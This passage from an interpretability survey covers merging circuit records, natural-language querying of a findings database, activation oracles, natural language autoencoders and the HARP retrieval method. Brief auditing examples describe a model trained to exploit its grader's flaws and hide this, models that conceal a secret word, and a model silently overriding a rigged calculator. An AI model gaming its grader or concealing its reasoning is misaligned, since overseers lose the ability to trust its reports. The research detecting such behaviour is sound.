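Attribution graphs have a more basic problem, because each link weight depends on the prompt. The source feature's activation changes with the input, and so does the attention weight if the link passes through an attention head. In this invented example, the same feature is equally active on two prompts:

| | Activation | Attention weight | Strength of the connection | Link weight |
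|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither the sum of the two weights, 4.5, nor their average, 2.25, matches the weight on either prompt. The average also can't predict the weight on a third prompt, because that depends on where the head attends, which the graphs treat as given. Using neurons instead of features doesn't solve this, since the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues trace also freeze the non-linear parts of the computation. Nodes are also hard to match across prompts, because each one stands for a feature at one token position, and the same word can be in a different position in the next prompt.

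Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from several prompts as future work. Friedman and Song have released a tool that combines a feature's scores across rephrasings of one fact, but they haven't evaluated it.

Until someone tests such a method, a record could list the number of prompts on which each link appears, how often it is positive or negative, and its range of weights. A link that is positive on 30 prompts and negative on 20 would remain visible instead of nearly cancelling out.

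### Shared components and shared functions

Joining circuits is useful only if models reuse components for more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* gave early evidence that they do. In the Colored Objects task, a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium's circuits for this task and for IOI shared 25 of 32 heads (78%) when the researchers kept the most important 2% of heads for each task. But a published circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

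Both circuits detect a repeated word, but the IOI circuit uses the repetition to exclude a name, while the Colored Objects circuit uses it to find the right object. The heads that direct the name movers away from the excluded name in IOI are also active in Colored Objects, but there they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance.

The researchers then forced four heads to behave as they would in IOI, by making them attend to the two wrong colours:

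| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The heads don't necessarily interact strongly, even though adding the two separate gains would predict an accuracy of 110%. If each change independently corrected its own share of the errors, the combined accuracy would be about 92%, close to the real figure. Accuracy is a worse metric than the logit difference for combining effects because it can't exceed 100%.

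Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested joining circuits more directly. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, and found a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they shared divided by the number of distinct units in the pair. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it by one place overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. Yet these three did worse than several other circuits on tasks they weren't found for, so overlap did not reliably indicate shared function.

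The researchers also merged circuits by keeping every unit that was in either one:

| Task | First circuit | Second circuit | Merged circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo (repeat the last item) | Repeat: fails | Reverse: fails | 78% |
| Copy | Repeat: 90% | Reverse: 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | Swap: 27% | Reverse: 96% | 45% |

In the first row, the merged circuit can do a task that neither original can. This shows that the parts are compatible, but not that the full model performs "echo" by combining them. The last row shows that merging can also destroy an ability. The order of merging matters too, because units outside the merged circuit get their replacement values from whichever circuit comes first, so a record of a merged circuit needs to include those values.

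Mondorf and colleagues used a small model trained on artificial data, and later work hasn't produced a general rule. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the model reused the IOI circuit, with extra links, on variants of the IOI prompt. It advises against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting. Its own experiments found partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task, but both versions asked for "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might handle the answer format rather than the reasoning. A program can flag this problem if records state the answer format.

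### Chains with shortcuts, and counterparts in other models

Lindsey and colleagues found that, given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". A chain of two records would capture this route but miss the shortcuts in the graph that run directly from Dallas to Austin.

An experiment can measure how much each route contributes. Suppose that suppressing the Dallas features lowers the logit of "Austin" by 3.0. When the researcher repeats the experiment while holding the Texas features at their normal values, the logit falls by only 1.2, so the route through Texas accounts for the other 1.8.

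A chain can also fail when both of its links are real. If component A changes B by 1, but C responds only when B changes by more than 2, then A has no effect on C. Matching the endpoints is enough to connect two SBML submodels, because the author defines the combined equations. A neural network's combined behaviour already exists, so a chain is a claim about that behaviour and can be wrong even when the endpoints match.

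Applying a finding to another model always requires a new experiment, because the same head number doesn't identify an equivalent head in a different model. The Colored Objects study is a good example. The researchers first found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium, then used it to predict that correcting the inhibition heads would change where the mover heads attend. As predicted, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average.

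Findings need checking even when they are transferred to an edited copy of the same model. Friedman and Song changed single facts in Gemma 2 2B and analyzed the edited models with the original transcoder. The replacement score, which measures how much of the computation the features capture, fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the changed fact but hardly changed on prompts about other facts. A record transferred to a new model should therefore include the dictionary's score on the relevant prompts in that model.

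### Merging two small circuits

The following records are invented. They describe circuits in the same small model, and the costs are reductions in the task score.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Output the name that occurs once | Output the colour of the object in the question |
| Metric | Logit of the right name minus the wrong one | Logit of the right colour minus the average of the wrong ones |
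| Replacement activations | Averages | From a contrasting prompt |
| Links | 3.1 → 5.2 → 7.4 → output | 3.1 → 6.0 → 7.4 → output; 7.6 → output |
| Type of link | Measured causal effects | Attributions between heads; measured effects on the output |
| Label for 7.4 | "Name mover" | "Colour copier" |
| Cost of removing 7.4 | 0.3 out of 3.0 | 1.2 out of 2.5 |

A merge could proceed in six steps.

1. Match identifiers. The program compares the checksums of the model weights and the numbering of the heads. Both match, so heads 3.1 and 7.4 are the same components in both records. If the components were features, the dictionaries would have to match too, or the program would need a recorded correspondence.
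2. Compare scope and metric. The tasks, metrics and replacement activations all differ. The program can join the two lists of links, but it mustn't average the costs of 0.3 and 1.2.
3. Type the links. The program keeps attributions separate from measured effects. It marks the gates as unknown, because both studies only damaged normal runs.
4. Keep conflicts side by side. Head 7.4 has two labels and two costs. The merged record keeps all four values with their sources. A program that chose one label would discard evidence that the head may have a more general role.
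5. Mark the result as a hypothesis. The researcher proposes that 3.1 detects repeated words in both tasks, that 7.4 copies the answer in both, and that 7.6 is a backup for 7.4 on names. The backup would explain why removing 7.4 costs so little there.
6. Test it by intervention. The researcher runs both tasks again with the same kind of replacement activations and removes the heads singly and together.

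After the fifth step, the merged record might include this:

```json
{
  "operation": "join",
  "inputs": ["record-1", "record-2"],
  "shared_components": ["3.1", "7.4"],
  "status": "hypothesis",
  "conflicts": [
    { "component": "7.4", "field": "label",
      "values": { "record-1": "name mover",
                  "record-2": "colour copier" } }
  ],
  "prediction": "On names, removing 7.4 and 7.6 together costs more than the sum of their separate costs"
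}
```

Writing the prediction down before the test prevents the researcher from fitting the claim to the results. Suppose that the test gives these scores:

| Heads removed | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 7.4 and 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

In the names task, removing heads 7.4 and 7.6 separately lowers performance by 0.4 and 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 2.1. This supports the claim that 7.6 is a backup. In the colours task, the separate drops are 1.2 and 0.4, and removing both lowers performance by exactly their sum, 1.6. The two heads therefore behave like an OR gate on names and an ADDER gate on colours, so the merged record has to store the gate type for each task.

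The result for head 3.1 is harder to interpret. Removing it lowers the score by 2.0 on names but only 0.1 on colours, which doesn't support the claim that both tasks depend on it. But another head might be compensating for its removal on colours, as 7.6 does for 7.4 on names. The researcher could check by restoring 3.1 alone in a corrupted run of the colours task. Until then, the merged record should list its role in that task as unconfirmed, not refuted.

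## Answering questions in ordinary language

People could question a shared database of findings in ordinary language, but questions that sound alike may need very different operations.

| Operation | Example | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What does head 9.9 in GPT-2 small do? | Fetch the records for one identifier |
| Search by meaning | Which heads copy names? | Find labels that mean the same thing in different words |
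| Graph traversal | Which heads affect 9.9 through other heads? | Follow links from record to record |
| Counting | How many heads have both a role label and an ablation test? | Check every record |
| Comparison across studies | Do two studies agree on how faithful the IOI circuit is? | Match the prompts, metric and ablation method, then compare the results |
| "What would happen if" | What happens to the answer if I switch off 9.9? | Find a recorded intervention or run a new one |

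Lookup questions are the easiest to answer, and Neuronpedia's API already does this for features. "What would happen if" questions are the hardest, because nobody may have recorded the right intervention. The software could then run the experiment or predict the result from the effects of similar interventions. It has to label each result as recorded, newly measured or predicted, since predictions can be badly wrong when attention heads take over each other's roles.

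### Where search by similarity fails

Embedding search turns the question and every record into lists of numbers, then returns the records whose numbers are most similar to the question's. It can match "copying head" with "name mover", which a keyword search would miss. It handles identifiers badly, so Chouman and colleagues combine it with exact matching when they search their Manifestation Units. It also fails on several questions that look simple.

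Counting records requires a condition that each record either meets or fails, but a similarity search only ranks them. Suppose a database has records for 30 heads that copy names, and the search returns the ten records most similar to the question. A language model that counts the results will report ten heads. If only four heads copy names, the search still returns ten records, and the model may count some of the other six.

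Embedding search fails on negation because "copies names" and "doesn't copy names" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings are often close. A search for heads that don't copy names will tend to return heads that do. No single record contains the answer to a question like "Which name movers has nobody ablated?", so the software has to list all the name movers and remove those with an ablation test.

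Missing records cause a similar problem. The search always returns the record nearest to the question, even if none is relevant. A minimum similarity score would help, but the right cut-off varies with the wording of the question.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when they built an automated system for interpretability research. Keyword search missed related studies that used different terms, while unrestricted search by meaning returned studies that were on topic but revealed little about the mechanism.

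### Translating a question into a query

A language model can instead translate the question into a formal query, which the database runs exactly. Mechanist has a step of this kind, which rewrites a question in terms of technique, component, task, ability and target model. For example, it turns "Are language and reasoning abilities separable in large language models?" into one search for work on reasoning circuits and residual-stream probes and another for neuroscience on the brain's language network.

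Mechanist also writes an imaginary abstract for a paper that would answer the question, then looks for real papers that resemble it. This helps find papers that use different terms from the question, but might also favour papers that agree with the answer the imaginary abstract assumes.

Wang, Fang and colleagues tested their database by its effect on the hypotheses the system generated, which covered a narrower range without it. That is useful evidence for a brainstorming tool, but it doesn't measure how often the system translates a question correctly. For a database of findings, accuracy matters more, because a query can run without an error message and still answer the wrong question. Some likely mistakes are:

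- **Wrong term.** The model translates "copies names" as `name_mover` and leaves out the backup name movers.
- **Missing scope.** It omits the model's name, so the results mix heads from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.
- **Lost records.** It requires every head to have an ablation test, so heads without one disappear from the list.
- **Double counting.** One test that removed three heads appears in three rows, and the model reports three tests.
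- **Misread bounds.** A user asks for copy scores above 0.97. A record that gives "above 0.95" might qualify, but the query treats it as a definite yes or no.

A database can reject a query with a misspelled field name, and software can check that every term is in the schema, but neither check would catch the mistakes above. The software should therefore show the user the query and a short paraphrase of it, such as "heads labelled name mover in GPT-2 small, with or without ablation tests". Developers can also test the translator on questions whose answers they know.

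### One question from start to finish

Take the question "Which heads in GPT-2 small copy names, and what happens to the answer if I switch them off?" Suppose that the property graph from earlier contains three findings and two ablation tests from the IOI paper, and that `TARGETS` links each test to every head it removed. The query could be:

```
MATCH (f:Finding {term: "name_mover"})
      -[:ABOUT]->(h:Head {model: "gpt2-small"})
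OPTIONAL MATCH (t:Test {type: "mean_ablation"})-[:TARGETS]->(h)
RETURN h.layer, h.head, f.id, t.id, t.setting, t.result
```

`OPTIONAL` keeps heads that have no ablation test. The query returns four rows:

| Head | Finding | Test | Setting | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | F1 | T1 | Full model, all three heads removed | Falls by 5% |
| 9.9 | F2 | T1 | Full model, all three heads removed | Falls by 5% |
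| 9.9 | F2 | T2 | Isolated circuit, only 9.9 removed | Falls from 2.62 to 2.26 |
| 10.0 | F3 | T1 | Full model, all three heads removed | Falls by 5% |

A careless summary might report a fall of 15% by adding the three falls of 5%, though all three rows describe the same test. It might also cite T2 for the claim that switching off head 9.9 lowers the score by 14%, although T2 describes only the isolated circuit.

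A grounded answer links each statement to the records behind it and includes the conditions that limit it:

| Statement | Records | What the reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names | F1, F2, F3 | In over 95% of samples, the name was among the top five tokens each head promoted |
| Removing all three lowers the logit difference by 5% | T1 | Other heads take over, so the small effect doesn't show that these heads are unimportant |
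| Removing 9.9 from the isolated circuit lowers it from 2.62 to 2.26 | T2 | The starting value conflicts with the paper's text, which implies about 3.10 |
| The effect of removing just one of them from the full model is unknown | None found | The search covered only this database |

The second column should include the version of each record, so readers can still find the evidence after an author corrects it. Software can check that every number in the answer appears in a cited record, but it must also check that the component and setting match. Otherwise it would accept T2 as a result for the full model.

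### What "no result" can mean

An empty result may have several causes, and the answer should separate them.

| In the database | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| No record | "This database has no test of that." Somebody may have run one and not submitted it |
| A record marked "not tested" | "The authors did not test this" |
| A test that found no effect | "The authors tested this and found no clear effect", with the sample size and uncertainty |
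| A test without a number | "The authors report a large fall but give no exact value" |
| A dictionary the database doesn't cover | "This search did not include that dictionary" |

The last case already occurs. Neuronpedia is still adding dictionaries to its bulk exports, so a program that searches them for a feature about chess could find none because the relevant dictionary hasn't been added yet.

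Even "tested and absent" applies only to the conditions of the test. A feature that does not activate on 1,000 English sentences about chess may still activate on chess notation.

### Why an index of papers is different

The database behind Mechanist organises about 13,000 papers and research blogs by object of study, application and method. A language model extracted these attributes from each document, along with any stated findings and limitations, and left unclear attributes blank. Three people checked 100 random records and found an overall accuracy above 90%.

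To answer a question, Mechanist searches by keyword, meaning and title, then follows citations and shared methods or components to find more papers. It ranks papers higher if they do well in several searches. This approach suits questions such as "Which methods have researchers used to study belief?" or "Which combinations of method and task are rare?"

However, the IOI paper would have only one entry, although it makes claims about 26 heads in seven classes. Some of these claims have strong causal evidence, and others are tentative. The entry might give the object of study as "attention heads", which doesn't distinguish head 9.9 from head 10.7. A reader who asks what head 9.9 does would get a list of papers and have to search them for the answer.

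Ordinary citations have the same limitation, because they link whole papers. In an index of components, each result would link to the claim it supports or contradicts. The component index could still get authors, dates and background from a paper index, since every record has a source.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announce another index of studies, the Interpretability Explorer. It is a crowdsourced map of papers, tools and replications, grouped by topic. They also describe a community tool that helps AI agents repeat published experiments on other models and arrange the results in standard tables. If those tables included claim and component identifiers, software could link each replication to the original finding.

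### Activation oracles

Another approach is to ask questions about the activations directly instead of using stored findings. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model it would examine.

They first run the target model on a prompt and save activations v₁, v₂ and so on from one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own activation hᵢ to

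hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖

Dividing vᵢ by its length puts activations from different places on the same scale, but it also removes information about their strength. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the oracle's answers can't reflect that the second was twice as strong as the first.

The training data has about a million examples. Some contain questions about a model's instructions, some are yes-or-no classification tasks, and the rest require the oracle to predict the text before or after an activation.

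Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether oracles could find information that never appeared in the prompt. In the Taboo test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, they trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

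These results are impressive evidence of generalisation, but they are too low for an oracle to be a trustworthy reference. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little basis for doing so.

An activation oracle's correct answers can mislead too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that, and notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. For instance, an oracle that reports that a passage is about France may have recovered the word "Paris" and inferred the topic itself. Its answer would then reveal little about what the target model does with the word.

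### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², on the theory that any text allowing good reconstruction must contain much of the activation's information.

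They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, FVE is 0.70. Both models first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation, which brings FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

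Interventions support some of the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet, the NLA's text at the end of the first line suggested the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this text to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

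NLAs can also help find hidden causes. In an auditing test, a model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving an NLA the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and those of the original model revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

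The main known error is confabulation, in which the descriptions make specific claims that are false, and it happens often. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims generally damages reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. The researchers could measure these errors only for claims about the text, because nobody has a correct list of the model's "thoughts" to check the other claims against.

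*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points to one reason for the errors. Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true, so good reconstruction is weak evidence for a good explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The method's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

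Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbalisers into activation oracles. Simple changes to a question's wording shifted the scores by about 10%. They consider an oracle's confabulations harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because the question suggests a plausible answer.

### HARP searches stored activations

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether either kind of training is necessary. In July 2026 they introduced HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), which gives a language model a database of activations and tools for comparing them.

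They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored the activation at every token with the surrounding text, which produced 26 million pairs of activation and context for one layer. They subtracted the average activation from each activation because the nearest matches otherwise tend to be generic. The sparse autoencoder they compared with HARP was trained on roughly a billion activations.

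The agent, GPT-4o-mini, never sees the text that produced the activation under study. It has these tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `query_vector_db` | Finds the most similar stored activations and their contexts |
| `get_activations` | Runs sentences written by the agent through the model |
| `difference_of_means` | Finds a direction that separates two sets of activations |
| `subspace_projection` | Finds several directions when one isn't enough for a concept |
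| `project_out` | Removes chosen directions from the activation |
| `check_reconstruction`, `dot_product` | Measure how well the directions rebuild an activation, and how far it points along one of them |

To list the concepts in an activation a, the agent works in a loop. It retrieves similar activations and looks for a theme in their contexts, such as music. It then builds a direction for that theme:

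u = (v̄₊ − v̄₋) / ‖v̄₊ − v̄₋‖

where v̄₊ is the average of activations that fit the theme and v̄₋ the average of some that don't. Next it removes the direction from the original activation:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

For example, if a is (4, 3) and u is (1, 0), a′ is (0, 3). The agent searches again with a′. If music no longer dominates the results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next one. Otherwise, it revises the direction or removes several directions at once.

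Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle released by Karvonen and colleagues and with sparse autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection. In the detection tests below, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a named concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
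| Detect it among closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steer the model towards a concept (score out of 2) | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.02 |
| Find the Taboo word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Find which gender the model assumes the user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as the oracle when listing the main concepts in Wikipedia passages and summaries of US legislation. Between 24% and 31% of the oracle's later concepts duplicated earlier ones.

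The abstract's claim that HARP outperforms both rivals at finding secrets is too strong. The oracle was better at finding the secret word, and it would also score higher on a simple average of the word and gender tests (85.5% to 83.5%). The paper has no error bars, which matters for differences of two or three points. For the legislation test, HARP's first database contained too few legal documents to work well, so the researchers added some. This shows how easily users can extend HARP, but the researchers made no similar improvement to the rival methods. The sparse autoencoder's detection score also partly tests its labels, because each concept was the automatic label of one feature.

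The oracle scored 21% on Taboo in Karvonen and colleagues' paper and 80% in Balasubramanian and Feizi's, although both used the same 20 secret-word models. Balasubramanian and Feizi gave it one activation instead of a whole sequence, and they accepted related words, such as "music" for "song". The two scores therefore measure different things, like the two accuracy figures for IOI.

On the Taboo test, HARP came fairly close to the oracle with a single search. This suggests that much of the oracle's success could come from recognising activations like those in its training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi compare trained methods to a "lossy database", but accept that better training might extract more.

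### What direct questioning cannot replace

Direct questioning has an advantage for new models and unusual prompts, where nobody has recorded any findings. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask might learn more from an NLA than from a catalogue of old experiments. But these tools don't replace stored findings.

Oracles can't supply circuits. An activation at one layer may show that a model represents "Texas", but not which heads put that information there or which later components use it. HARP's developers acknowledge that its present tools can't handle computations spread over several layers. Karvonen and colleagues say that researchers who use oracles give up the ability to examine mechanisms, test hypotheses with targeted interventions and build cumulative knowledge.

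One of the NLA case studies combines the two approaches. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer. For separate evidence about the computation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then made an attribution graph, in which the model's earlier answer had more influence than the calculator's.

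Replication history is also missing. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, an NLA uses ordinary English in place of a learned dictionary. Its output is easy to read, but there is no numbered feature to which later researchers can attach a failed replication or a better label. The verbaliser also samples its text at random, as HARP's agent does, so the same activation can get a different description next time. A researcher can't cite the oracle's answer about an activation as a stable result unless somebody saves it.

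Saved answers could become records. HARP is the most suitable source because it returns a direction for each concept and a log of every tool it used, so other researchers can test the direction on new text. A record of an NLA's description would need the prompt, token and layer, the versions of both models, every sampled description, and the result of any intervention. The record should list the description as a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

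Direct methods might also help fill existing databases. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, passed the directions of stored sparse-autoencoder features to a verbaliser and sometimes got reasonable labels. They also tried using NLAs to score labels from other methods. Converting a label into an activation and comparing that with the feature worked poorly, but comparing the label with the verbaliser's text worked better. They stress that these trials were informal and that they don't know why the method sometimes works, so labels produced this way need the same tests as any others.
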